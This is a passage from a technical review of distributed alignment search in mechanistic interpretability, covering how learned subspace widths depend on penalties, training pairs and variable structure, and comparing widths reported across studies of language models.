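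Keeping 1% of the activation, or 41 dimensions, adds 0.01 nats to the loss. To offset this, those dimensions must together raise the label's probability from about 0.891 to 0.900 on every pair, or prevent a drop from 0.9 to 0.1 on four or five of every 1,000 pairs. Preventing those drops would raise IIA by about half a percentage point. The tutorial's final accuracy of 0.96 comes from 1,000 test pairs and has a standard error of 0.6 points, so the test could not reliably show whether the 41 dimensions mattered.

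Penalty weights from different studies are not directly comparable. Makou and colleagues use a weight of 0.05, much smaller than the tutorial's, but their boundary is presumably a share of 128 candidate dimensions. If so, each dimension adds 0.00039 nats to the loss, 1.6 times as much as in the tutorial.

A made-up example shows how much the weight can matter. Suppose that a block of k dimensions leaves an avoidable loss of 0.5 × e^(−k/10) nats, so every ten further dimensions cut the remainder by a factor of 2.72. The boundary should settle where the next dimension saves less than it costs:

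| Penalty weight | Price per dimension (nats) | Resulting width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0024 | 30 |
| 1.0 | 0.00024 | 53 |
| 0.05 | 0.000012 | 83 |
| 0 | 0 | no limit |

The network is the same in all four rows. Its first 46 dimensions capture 99% of the possible improvement, and the penalty on width determines how much of the remaining 1% the learned subspace also captures. In a network where the 20th dimension mattered a great deal and the 21st not at all, the learned width would be 20 at any reasonable penalty weight above zero.

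### The smallest width a variable needs

A learned width is large only in comparison with the smallest width that could have worked. Let μ_j be the average activation when the variable has value j and everything else is equal. To change the value from i to j, the swap must add μ_j − μ_i, so a block is wide enough if it contains all these differences.

A yes/no variable has only one difference between its values, so one direction is enough. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses a concept-erasure method called LEACE, which changes a representation as little as possible while preventing linear classifiers from using it to predict the concept. For a yes/no concept, LEACE also removes at most one direction.

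The learned direction need not be exact. Grant and colleagues describe a "behaviorally binary" subspace, which influences later layers only through the signs of its coordinates. Suppose the true direction is such a subspace, with value −1 on the base and +1 on the source, and DAS learns a direction tilted by θ from it. If the two activations differ in no other way, the swap produces the value cos 2θ along the true direction. This is positive for any tilt below 45 degrees, so the later layers respond as if the copy were perfect. Many different directions can therefore have the same loss, even at the correct width.

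A variable with v values has v averages, and the differences between them span at most v − 1 dimensions. The block needs all v − 1 if none of the averages lies in the flat space through the others. Three averages then form a triangle in a plane, and four form a tetrahedron in three dimensions. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) finds roughly these shapes in a model's representations of languages, with a triangle for three related languages and a tetrahedron for four.

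*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives a matching lower bound for a stricter requirement. It assumes k concepts with n values each, and one linear probe per value that must output one fixed score when its value is present and another when it is absent. Such a representation needs at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions, which is n − 1 per concept plus one shared by all of them. The paper gives constructions that reach this bound.

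A network can use fewer dimensions if wrong values don't all have to score the same. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for concepts with many values, notes that days of the week tend to form a circle. Seven days in general position need six dimensions, but on a circle they need two.

The days are harder to tell apart on the circle than in six dimensions. Suppose every activation has length 1 and the network picks the day whose direction matches best. On the circle, the right day scores 1 and each neighboring day scores 0.62, a gap of 0.38. In six dimensions, with the days spread as far apart as possible, every wrong day scores −0.17 and the gap is 1.17. With 100 values on a circle, the gap shrinks to 0.002, so the network would need much larger activations or much more precise later layers.

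If a variable's values lie on a circle and the block is one dimension too narrow to hold it, copying the block from source to base produces activations that do not correspond to any value. Grant and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with a circle of radius r. If the source is at (r, 0) and the base is at (0, r), copying only the first coordinate from source to base gives (r, r), which is 41% further from the center than either original point.

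Packing can go beyond circles. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) trained a small network to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature active in each group at a time, so each group behaved like one variable with 20 possible values and an "off" state. Each group's 21 states would span 20 dimensions if they were in general position, but the network stored each group in five.

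Their method for recovering the groups then divided the 12 dimensions into two blocks of six. It looks for a rotation in which data points lie close to their nearest neighbors inside each block, without using swaps. Two of the 12 dimensions held neither group, but the method had to put them somewhere, and each block got one. Both blocks were correct, but each was one dimension larger than the information it held.

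Appapogu and colleagues add that the dimension of a many-valued concept is generally not known in advance and probably varies a lot between concepts. The price-tagging variables are easier because they are true-or-false and their minimum dimension is one.

### Why a learned width can be larger than the minimum

The argument for one dimension assumes that the network always represents the variable the same way. If it uses one direction for "above the lower limit" in some prompts and a different one in others, the block must include both. A yes/no variable can therefore need one dimension for each such group of prompts.

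If a network stores a variable twice and the two copies always agree, the base and the source differ along a single direction that changes both copies, so a one-dimensional swap updates both. The block needs a second dimension only if the copies vary separately and later layers use both.

Extra copies also make it harder to identify a single subspace. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, looked for gender and profession in BERT's activations for short biographies. Logistic regression (a linear classifier) and LEACE both found subspaces from which a new classifier could predict the concept as well as from the whole activation. A classifier could still find a substantial amount of the same information outside the logistic regression subspace, but almost none outside the LEACE subspace. These experiments measure what a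 classifier can extract, and BERT itself may not use all of it.

A non-linear code can make even a true-or-false variable need several dimensions. Zaghw and colleagues give an example in which a concept is true when exactly one of two coordinates is 1. If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1), the concept is false for both, so copying it should change nothing. But copying only the first coordinate gives (1, 0), which makes the concept true. When all four combinations are equally common, swapping one coordinate gives the wrong value half the time. If the concept depends on whether the number of ones among n coordinates is odd, the block needs all n.

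The training procedure can also widen the block. A high temperature raises the loss for narrow blocks early on, and if the extra directions are harmless, little moves the boundary back inward later. Stopping early has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the best score, and scores on only 200 pairs often tie. With a linear temperature schedule, the mask's edge is still about 126 dimensions wide at step 400. If the best score first appears at that step and the boundary is still moving inward, the reported block is wider than full training would produce. Poor optimization can also widen the block by spreading one direction of the variable over several rows of the rotation, all of which the block must then include.

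Most of these effects increase the learned width, so it is best read as an upper estimate. If a snapped block reproduces the labels, its dimensions are enough for those pairs, and the smallest sufficient number cannot be larger. The objective provides no matching lower limit. The estimate also depends on the inputs, since a wider range of prompts could reveal more directions that the variable needs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats swap tests as a weaker condition than a full causal abstraction because they use only values that the network produces on some input.

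The exception is a width that comes with a poor score or a heavy penalty. In the made-up example, a weight of 10 gives a block of 30 dimensions, but 5% of the avoidable loss remains, so 30 dimensions are too few to capture everything the network uses. Repeating the search at two or three penalty weights and comparing both the losses and the widths would show whether this is happening and how much the penalty affects the reported width.

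## The widths that training settled on in language models

If the calculations above are right, a learned width is an upper estimate that depends on the penalty, the training pairs and where the boundary started. At least four studies have published widths from trained language models that can be compared with this expectation. The widths range from about 12 dimensions to more than 2,100.

### Narrow blocks with high scores

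Wu and colleagues published the first widths, from Alpaca on the price-tagging task. They sampled 100 runs from their experiments and tracked the boundary's width and the IIA through training. They counted a run as a success if the width stayed above zero and as a failure if it shrank to zero, which they took to mean that the site plays no significant causal role. In the successful runs, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the activation, or 205 to 410 of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions.

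In the plot behind these figures, a width of 1 on the vertical axis means half the activation, because each of the two equal blocks can take up at most half. A block that takes up 5–10% of the activation therefore appears at 0.1 to 0.2, while axis values of 0.05 to 0.10 correspond to only 102 to 205 dimensions. The paper's text gives the width as 5–10% of "the representation space", so 205 to 410 dimensions is the natural reading. Two variables of that size would together take up 10–20% of the activation, although two true-or-false facts could fit in two dimensions.

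In the successful runs, IIA rose quickly and then held steady while the width kept shrinking. This is good evidence that the discarded dimensions mattered little to the answers, but weaker evidence that the remaining ones did matter, because a flat curve doesn't show how much further the block could have shrunk before the score fell. The in-training scores are also noisy because each comes from only 200 pairs, though averaging over a group of runs reduces the noise somewhat.

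A boundary penalty would also make the width keep falling while IIA stays flat. The paper's objective has no such penalty, and cross-entropy alone can push the boundary inward, but a penalty would explain the curves at least as well. If the Alpaca runs used one, as Wu's tutorial does, its weight helped determine the final widths of 5–10%.

Sorting the runs by their final width can also put them in the wrong group. A run that finds the variable counts as a failure if its boundary collapses, as if the site had no causal role, and a run that never reproduces the labels counts as a success if its block stays wide. The text gives no count for either group and no success rate for the search.

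The learned alignments worked outside their training prompts. Wu and colleagues trained one with the price range fixed at 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and tested it with a range of 2.51 to 5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second, both close to Alpaca's accuracy on the plain task. In two other tests, the best IIA was 0.83, compared with 0.86 on the original prompts. One test put unrelated sentences in front of the prompt, and the other had Alpaca answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

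These are useful checks on the direction of the subspace, but the price-range test cannot detect extra dimensions. The base and the source presumably have the same price range within each test, so the block can include a direction that stores its limits without affecting the score.

Makou and colleagues found much narrower blocks in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their task, a model sees a series of unrelated tokens, then the beginning of the series again, and has to predict the next token. Boundless DAS settled on about 29 of 512 dimensions (5.7%) in the smallest model and about 12 of 2,048 (0.6%) in the largest. IIA was 1.0 throughout.

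The variable in these runs may be the answer itself. In the same study's whole-activation swaps, both the activation and the label come from the source, so a swap succeeds when the model outputs the source's next token. If the Boundless DAS runs were labeled the same way, a wide block would do no harm at the upper layers, as with RAVEL's training pairs. Only the penalty and the cap of 128 candidate dimensions would then keep the block narrow.

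The falling percentage also exaggerates the trend. The share fell almost tenfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the number of dimensions fell by a factor of only 2.4. The rest of the drop comes from the largest model's activation being four times as long. Twelve dimensions are few for a variable that can take thousands of values, but they could be enough. If a network used only the sign of each coordinate, 12 coordinates would distinguish 4,096 values.

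### Starting at half the activation

The GPT-2 results are harder to interpret. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied both versions of DAS to GPT-2 small in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, which answers a criticism of the method. The task, also used in the masking demonstration above, is to finish sentences like "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave a drink to" with the right name. Their high-level model first computes the name position, a yes/no variable for whether the repeated name (here Tom) came first in the sentence. It then uses this variable to pick the correct name, which had 20 possible values in their data.

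The fixed-size DAS runs used one dimension for the name position and 20 for the correct name. The Boundless DAS runs started the boundary at half the activation and gave the penalty a weight of 2.0. Training used two sentence templates and testing used a third, with the same 20 names in both.

At the combined output of the attention heads in layer 8 (counting from 0), the learned block for the name position covered 14.88% of the activation, or about 114 dimensions. At the same point in layer 9, the block for the correct name covered 46.87%, or 360 dimensions.

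For the name position, Boundless DAS and the fixed-size swap reached about the same IIA, so the 113 additional dimensions brought no noticeable gain. For the correct name, Boundless DAS did better than the 20-dimensional swap. The paper shows the margin only in a plot, but the 20-dimensional swap was easy to beat, with an IIA of just 13% at the attention heads' output.

The better score for the correct name does not establish that the network needs 360 dimensions. The network may use more than 20 there, or 20 good directions may exist that training on 200 pairs did not find, in which case the wider block made the search easier. Fixed-size runs at 50, 100 and 200 dimensions would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the study has none. Wider blocks do not always score better, since copying the heads' whole output, the widest possible block, gave an IIA of 0%, lower than the 20-dimensional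 swap.

The 360 dimensions are also suspiciously close to the starting width of 384, but the boundary was probably free to move. If the code stores the boundary as a share of the activation, the learning rate of 0.05 allows a shift of about 38 dimensions per update, so the penalty alone could have shrunk the block from half the activation to nothing in about ten updates. Training lasted 100 updates if the Boundless runs used the same batch size and number of passes as the fixed-size runs. The cross-entropy loss must therefore have kept the block from shrinking to nothing, and since the score also improved, the width may have been useful.

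That argument works less well for the name position. With a weight of 2.0, each of the 768 dimensions adds 0.0026 nats to the loss, about eleven times as much as in the Alpaca tutorial, so the block of 114 dimensions adds 0.30 nats. To offset this, the block would have to make the correct label about a third more probable, on average, than a very narrow block does, yet IIA was no better. Perhaps the extra dimensions made right answers more confident without correcting wrong ones, or perhaps the run ended while the boundary was still moving inward.

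Wu and colleagues also plotted how much each of GPT-2's twelve attention heads contributes to the learned subspace. With a single direction, the heads that matter most in their ablation tests stand out. With Boundless DAS, the contrast between heads is much weaker, which they take as a sign of "a much more distributed subspace". But the contrast could also be weak because most of the 114 directions have no effect. Nothing would then determine which heads those directions draw on, and a random set of directions weights all twelve heads about equally.

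The information in layer 8 is spread over many heads but may still be one-dimensional. Swapping one direction inside any single head gave an IIA of 0%. The two most important heads together stayed under 20%, and reaching the full score took nearly all the heads. But a single direction running through all the heads did about as well as the 114-dimensional block.

### A failed search that ended at half the activation

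Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry digit of column addition in Olmo-3 7B, an open-weight model with the same activation size as Alpaca. In 2,147 + 1,238, the ones column adds up to 15 and passes a carry of 1 to the tens column, which gives 3,385. With a carry of 0, the answer would be 3,375. Dalton paired problems with opposite carries into the same column, choosing them so that swapping the carry changes exactly one digit of the answer. Dalton counted a swap as correct only if the model wrote the complete predicted answer.

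Dalton trained separate rotations for two versions of the model, one taken after supervised fine-tuning and the finished one, which had also been through preference training and reinforcement learning. For each version, Dalton screened four layers and two token positions, then chose the best of three seeds on 256 tuning pairs. The best site in both versions was layer 7, just before the model computes the column.

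| | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned width | 2,137 (52.2%) | 2,102 (51.3%) |
| Complete predicted answer, tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Complete predicted answer, 64 held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

On the held-out pairs, the swap worked once in the earlier version and eight times in the finished one. A failed search in Alpaca ended with a width of zero, but in Olmo-3 the width ended at about half the activation. Both Olmo-3 searches would count as successes under the rule that Wu and colleagues used to sort their runs.

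Dalton's appendix doesn't report a penalty, starting width or number of updates, so any explanation of the difference is partly guesswork. The simplest guess is that the boundary started at half the dimensions, as in the GPT-2 study, and hardly moved, since the learned widths are only 89 and 54 dimensions above the halfway point of 2,048. A penalty would have moved the boundary inward unless the cross-entropy loss counteracted it, so there was probably none. Training may also have been short, because with the batch size and number of passes that Wu and colleagues used for Alpaca, 1,024 pairs would allow only 48 updates, compared with about 940 for Alpaca.

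The training pairs probably contributed too. For "above the lower limit" in price tagging, copying nothing gives the right label in six of the nine combinations of base and source, so a width of zero is a tolerable fallback when the site does not hold the variable. Every one of Dalton's pairs requires a changed digit, so copying nothing gets all of them wrong. Cross-entropy on the other digits still favors leaving the activation alone, but the loss on the changed digit is high at a width of zero. A width of zero is therefore a sign of failure only when copying nothing does well on the training data.

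In the finished model, the swap rarely changed the answer, even though it replaced half the activation at that token. An effect this weak would leave the boundary near its starting point. The swap had a larger effect in the earlier version, but the effect was mostly harmful, since it altered other digits in more than a third of the pairs.

It is also doubtful that the model represented a carry where the search looked. Linear classifiers trained on the last token of the prompt recovered the incoming carry 71–74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the model's written working, they did hardly better than that guess. Dalton also copied whole activations at eight consecutive tokens in layer 27, and in 64 pairs this never produced the predicted answer. As Dalton points out, the carry could still be in other places or in a form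 that these methods miss. But no result ties the learned dimensions, about 2,100 of them, to the carry, so their number is not an estimate of how many dimensions a carry needs.

### Comparing the widths

The table lists the published widths. The Alpaca scores are the best across all sites for the two high-level models that fit, because the paper gives no separate figure for the 100 sampled runs.

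| Study | Model and site | Variable | Width | IIA | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | Alpaca 7B, seven layers, one token at a time | Mostly true-or-false facts about a price | 205–410 (5–10%) | 0.86 and 0.90 at best | 1,000 new pairs for the best scores, 200 for the curves |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 small, attention output, layer 8 | Whether the repeated name comes first | 114 (14.88%) | About the same as one fixed dimension | Unseen sentence template |
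| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 small, attention output, layer 9 | Correct name, 20 values | 360 (46.87%) | Better than 20 fixed dimensions | Unseen template, same names |
| Dalton | Olmo-3 7B after supervised fine-tuning, layer 7 | Incoming carry | 2,137 (52.2%) | 0.016 | 64 new pairs |
| Dalton | Olmo-3 7B, finished model, layer 7 | Incoming carry | 2,102 (51.3%) | 0.125 | 64 new pairs |
| Makou and colleagues | Pythia-70m, layer output | Next token in a copied series | About 29 (5.7%) | 1.0 | Unclear |
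| Makou and colleagues | Pythia-1.4b, layer output | Next token in a copied series | About 12 (0.6%) | 1.0 | Unclear |

The widths don't grow with the number of values a variable can take. The true-or-false variables in the table have blocks of 114 to 2,137 dimensions, though one dimension could be enough. The next token in a series has by far the most possible values but the narrowest blocks.

Differences in training probably explain much of this. The penalty's weight cannot be the whole explanation, since it was nearly seven times as large per dimension in GPT-2 as in Pythia and the GPT-2 blocks were still wider. The Pythia runs were capped at 128 candidates, so they could not reach a width like 360. The amount of training data also varied, from 20,000 pairs for Alpaca to 1,024 for Olmo-3 and 200 for GPT-2. A complete rotation for GPT-2 has almost 295,000 independent entries, so 200 pairs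 leave it badly underdetermined, and chance largely determines any spare directions in the block.

Comparisons within one study are safer because the settings stay the same. In GPT-2, the block for 20 names is wider than the block for a yes/no fact, as expected, although the blocks are in different layers. The carry's block has almost the same width in both versions of Olmo-3. With scores this low, a shared starting point is a more likely reason than later training leaving the carry's representation unchanged.

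### Pronoun choice: three subspaces without published widths

Other papers use Boundless DAS to find subspaces but don't report their sizes. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* applies it to texts in which, for example, a technician goes by "they", a customer goes by "she", and the language model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. The paper tests three high-level models of how the language model chooses. Under group binding, it looks up the pronoun that the text gave the technician and answers "they". Under recency, it repeats the last pronoun, "she". Under stereotype, it ignores the text and answers "he", because it associates technicians with men.

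After searching over layers in six models, the researchers trained again at the best layer for each mechanism on three data sets, each built to separate one mechanism from the other two. In each cell, the first number is the best IIA from the layer search, on mixed data, and the second is the IIA on the data set meant to isolate that mechanism.

| Model | Group binding | Stereotype | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|
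| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.58 | 0.78 / 0.80 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.60 / 0.38 | 0.78 / 0.89 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.94 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.64 / 0.84 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.72 / 0.78 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.00 / 0.52 | 0.90 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 / 0.93 | 0.84 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.87 |

Scores for Gemma-2 9B were nearly perfect on the mixed data but fell to between 0.52 and 0.70 on the data that distinguish the mechanisms. The lower scores are a better guide to whether a rotation has isolated a mechanism, because two mechanisms often predict the same pronoun on mixed data, and a rotation can score well there without isolating either.

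To test whether the three subspaces are distinct, the researchers froze each rotation and scored it on all three data sets. The recency rotation scored differently from the other two. In Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, it scored 0.90 on the data set that isolates recency, while the others scored 0.32 and 0.39. The rotations for group binding and stereotype tended to score high and low on the same data sets. In three of the six models, their scores were within 0.05 of each other on every data set, though in Gemma-2 9B they were as much as 0.26 apart. The researchers conclude that these two mechanisms behave as one overlapping subspace.

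Similar scores can come from separate subspaces, however. In Qwen2.5 7B, the group-binding rotation acts at layer 14 and the stereotype rotation at layer 7. Blocks in different layers have no dimensions in common, so they can resemble each other only in their effects. The overlap between two blocks in the same layer can be measured, but it is meaningful only if their widths are known. Two blocks of widths w₁ and w₂ in a space of d dimensions must share at least w₁ + w₂ − d dimensions. Blocks as wide as the two from Olmo-3 would share at least 143 dimensions if they were in the same activation, whatever they encoded, while two blocks that each spanned 5% of the dimensions might share none.

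The study does not report the width of any of its subspaces, although each training run learned a width. Its training data are larger than Dalton's, with about 11,500 pairs per data set. The code is public, so recovering the widths would take some computing time but no new method.

A separate experiment on attention heads offers some support for a shared mechanism. The researchers looked for heads that copy a person's role and pronoun as a unit, which they assume both group binding and stereotype rely on. Removing 11 such heads cut accuracy in OLMo-2 1B from 0.94 to 0.16, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by 0.07. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing the targeted heads had no more effect than removing random ones. The experiment shows that a few heads matter for this kind of copying in most of the models, but their link to both mechanisms remains an assumption because the test does not separate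 group binding from stereotype.

The study's most prominent figure, that the three mechanisms together account for 91–99.5% of model behavior, does not depend on the learned subspaces. The researchers copied the entire activation from source to base at the chosen layer, with no trained rotation, and recorded the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". They then fitted a small model that adds up a weight for each mechanism's preferred pronoun, and compared its probabilities with the recorded ones. The 91–99.5% measures how similar the two probability distributions are, not the share of correct predictions. The measure is lenient, since the stereotype mechanism alone scores between 0.87 and 0.99 across the ten models in that experiment.

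## What happens when the size is fixed by hand and varied

Each width in the last section came from one training run, which gives one size and one score. The direct way to learn how much size matters is to train fixed-size DAS at several values of k and plot the score against k. Several research groups have done this, usually with a handful of sizes.

Neither end of that curve needs any training, so the shape in between is what a sweep adds.

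If the score reaches its best value at a small k and stays there as k grows, a few directions carry the variable and the extra directions in a wider block are unnecessary. The smallest k that reaches the best score is then a tighter estimate of how many dimensions the variable uses than a learned width, which could have settled at any k with that score.

A score that keeps rising as the size grows is harder to interpret. The network may spread the variable over many directions. Training may also find a good subspace more easily when it has more dimensions, as may have happened in GPT-2, where a learned block of 360 dimensions scored higher than a fixed block of 20. Or the wider block may include other information from which later layers can recompute the variable.

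If the score rises and then falls as the block grows, the block may have begun to overwrite something that should have kept its value from the base. This is unavoidable only when there are no harmless directions left to add. Until then, a block of k + 1 dimensions can include one and do as well as the best block of k. A fall at a size far below d therefore suggests poor training, or a subspace that fits the training pairs better than new ones.

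### Equal pairs and entailed words

Geiger and colleagues ran the first sweeps on small networks they had trained on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. For example, A, A, B, B gives yes, and A, B, C, C gives no. Each network has three layers of 16 or 32 neurons and solves the task perfectly. The high-level model computes two true-or-false variables, "the left pair is equal" and "the right pair is equal", and checks whether they have the same value.

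Each variable gets a block of k dimensions. The table gives the IIA in the first layer; guessing would score 0.50. The last two columns are for alternative high-level models, one that represents only whether the left pair is equal and one that represents only which object comes first.

| Neurons in the layer | Dimensions per variable | Both equalities | Left equality only | First object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
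| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

With both equalities, the score rises steeply at first and then levels off as dimensions are added. In the smaller network, one dimension per variable covers about three quarters of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, and two cover 94% of it. A true-or-false variable can be represented in one dimension, but a second clearly helps here. One possible reason is that the first layer represents "unequal" along different directions depending on how the two objects differ.

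At the largest size, the two eight-dimensional blocks fill the 16-dimensional layer. The perfect score means that the layer splits into two halves, one for each equality, and that the later layers need nothing else from it. An equality may still need fewer than eight dimensions.

Size matters much less than the choice of variable and layer. The "first object" model does not score above chance at any size. In the second layer, the best score for both equalities is 0.57 in the smaller network and 0.67 in the larger one, again at the widest setting.

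The second sweep used BERT, which Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence makes another true. The two sentences differ in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", and a negation reverses the relation. The high-level model has two true-or-false variables, "there is a negation" and "the first word entails the second". The researchers swapped dimensions of the activation from which BERT makes its final classification:

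| Variables | Layer | 64 dimensions each | 128 each | 256 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and word relation | 7 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Negation and word relation | 9 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Negation and word relation | 11 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Word relation only | 7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Word relation only | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Word relation only | 11 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

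The score clearly falls only in layer 11 with two variables. There, two blocks of 256 take up 512 of the 768 dimensions and leave only 256 for everything else, while a single block of 256 scores 1.00. We would expect this if the harmless directions ran out, although two blocks may also be harder to train than one. The small rises elsewhere are less reliable because the scores are on the training pairs. A wider block may partly have memorized these pairs, since there were at most 24,000 of them for a rotation with almost 295,000 independent entries.

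The 64-dimensional block had a perfect score, but it stored the two words themselves rather than the relation "the first word entails the second", which later layers could still work out from them. Geiger and colleagues showed this by freezing the learned rotation and training a second one inside the block, which found the identity of one of the words in half of the block's dimensions with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. In the equality networks, the same test stayed at chance, so those blocks held the relation and not the objects.

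The smallest size in the BERT sweep was 64 dimensions, and a sweep down to one dimension might have revealed a problem. A single direction can represent a true-or-false fact but is poorly suited to representing the identities of two words, so a low score at k = 1 and a perfect score at k = 64 would have suggested that the block held more than the fact.

### One to 32 dimensions, scored on a classifier

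The sweep with the most sizes comes from Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, who studied whether a language model represents the correctness of an answer. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, with right and wrong answers to each. They fed a model a question with an answer, stored its activation at the last token, and searched for the true-or-false variable "this answer is correct" at nine sizes from 1 to 32. The score is the AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the seven sizes in their full table:

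| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.742 | 0.741 | **0.762** | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | **0.784** | 0.783 | 0.763 | 0.779 | 0.739 | 0.754 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3B | 0.943 | **0.944** | **0.944** | 0.941 | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.935 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.924 | 0.925 | **0.927** | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.909 | 0.905 | **0.916** | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.894 |

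The best size is between one and five dimensions in every model, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the causal effect fits in at most five. However, the data can't distinguish a best size of five from a best size of one. One dimension scores within 0.011 of the best size in all five models, and the gap between the best and worst sizes is 0.009 to 0.045, depending on the model. The sweep used one random seed, and its table has no error bars. In a related sweep on the same data, without swaps, scores typically varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between data splits. Scores also change unevenly with size. For example, GPT-2 Large drops from 0.779 at five dimensions to 0.739 at eight, then recovers to 0.754 at 16.

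The fall at 32 dimensions probably happens because the extra directions add noise that the classifier fits. Running out of dimensions is an unlikely cause, since even the smallest of these models has 768 numbers per activation.

The sweep is also weaker causal evidence than the others because it doesn't test how the language model responds to the swaps. Cho and colleagues trained the rotation on stored activations, without loading the model. The objective rewards a swap between a correct and an incorrect answer if it flips the prediction of a separate classifier, so the score doesn't depend on what the model's later layers would do with the altered activation.

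A classifier can learn a variable from dimensions that the network doesn't use. In the version of the worked example with a third neuron, h₃, that the output formula ignores, h₃ might hold a copy of x₁. A classifier could learn x₁ from h₃ alone, and swapping h₃ would flip the classifier's prediction without changing the network's answer. A sweep scored this way measures how many dimensions a classifier needs, which could be more or fewer than the network uses.

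Another experiment in the paper does test the model's own output. Adding a multiple of the learned direction to Qwen2 7B's activations while it wrote answers moved its error rate from 0.61 at one extreme of the multiple to 0.52 at the other, whereas a random direction changed it by less than a percentage point. Cho and colleagues say this shows that the direction matters but not how many directions there are.

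As in the equality networks, the choice of layer mattered far more than the number of dimensions. In the classifier sweeps without swaps, the best-performing model's AUC with five dimensions was 0.52 in the first layer and 0.92 in the best layer. In that best layer, going from one dimension to five raised the AUC only from 0.86 to 0.92.

### How benchmarks choose a size

*RAVEL* compares sizes with two scores. When swaps are meant to change a city's country, the Cause score is the share of swaps after which the model names the source's country. The Iso score is the share that leave other attributes, such as the city's language, unchanged. The benchmark's overall score is the average of the two.

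For each attribute in Llama-2 7B, the researchers trained DAS with 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions and kept the size that did best on development data. Wider blocks generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, as the earlier calculations predict. For most attributes, the best overall score came at 512 or 2,048 dimensions. Swapping all 4,096 dimensions scored 16 to 18 points lower than DAS, so the average score must fall at some point as the size grows to 4,096.

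The best size also depends on the training pairs, and suitable pairs can make a penalty on size unnecessary. The multi-task version of DAS in *RAVEL* adds pairs where the answer should stay the same, and it reached high overall scores with about 4% of the dimensions. In the same study, learned neuron masks worked best with a small size penalty when trained without these pairs, and usually with no penalty when trained with them. The researchers' explanation is that the added pairs already push the mask to select as few dimensions as possible.

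Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) automated part of the search in *HyperDAS*. It uses a second neural network that reads a description such as "the country of a city" and chooses which tokens and which subspace to swap. On the *RAVEL* tasks in Llama-3 8B, they tried subspace sizes from 32 to 2,048 and chose 128 for every attribute. Their overall score was 84.7, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS at a hand-picked token.

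A single size for everything is a strong assumption, since the number of values in *RAVEL* runs from 2 for the texture of an object to 986 for the past tense of a verb. If the 986 past tenses were in general position, the differences between them would span 985 dimensions. Yet on verbs the tool scored 93.0 on Cause and 98.9 on Iso with a block of 128, so the model presumably packs the verbs much more tightly. (The tool can choose a slightly different subspace for each pair of inputs, so the directions it uses may add up to more than 128 over the whole data set.)

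Sun and colleagues also removed the subspace, so that the tool swapped whole activations. On cities, Cause fell from 70.8 to 0.8 while Iso rose from 93.9 to 97.4. Swapping whole activations should change the country and the other attributes too, giving a high Cause and a low Iso. But the tool still chose which tokens to swap, and it had probably learned to choose ones where the swap has no effect, which satisfies every pair whose answer should stay the same. A low score at full width can therefore reflect how the search adapted to that width as well as what the activation contains.

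*MIB* fixes one size per variable:

| Variable | Possible values | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Carry in two-digit addition | 2 | 16 |
| Position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question | 4 | 16 |
| Two variables about the repeated name in the name-completion task | varies | 32 |
| Answer token in a multiple-choice question | letters | half the activation |
| Country, continent or language of a city, from *RAVEL* | 6 to 159 | an eighth of the activation |

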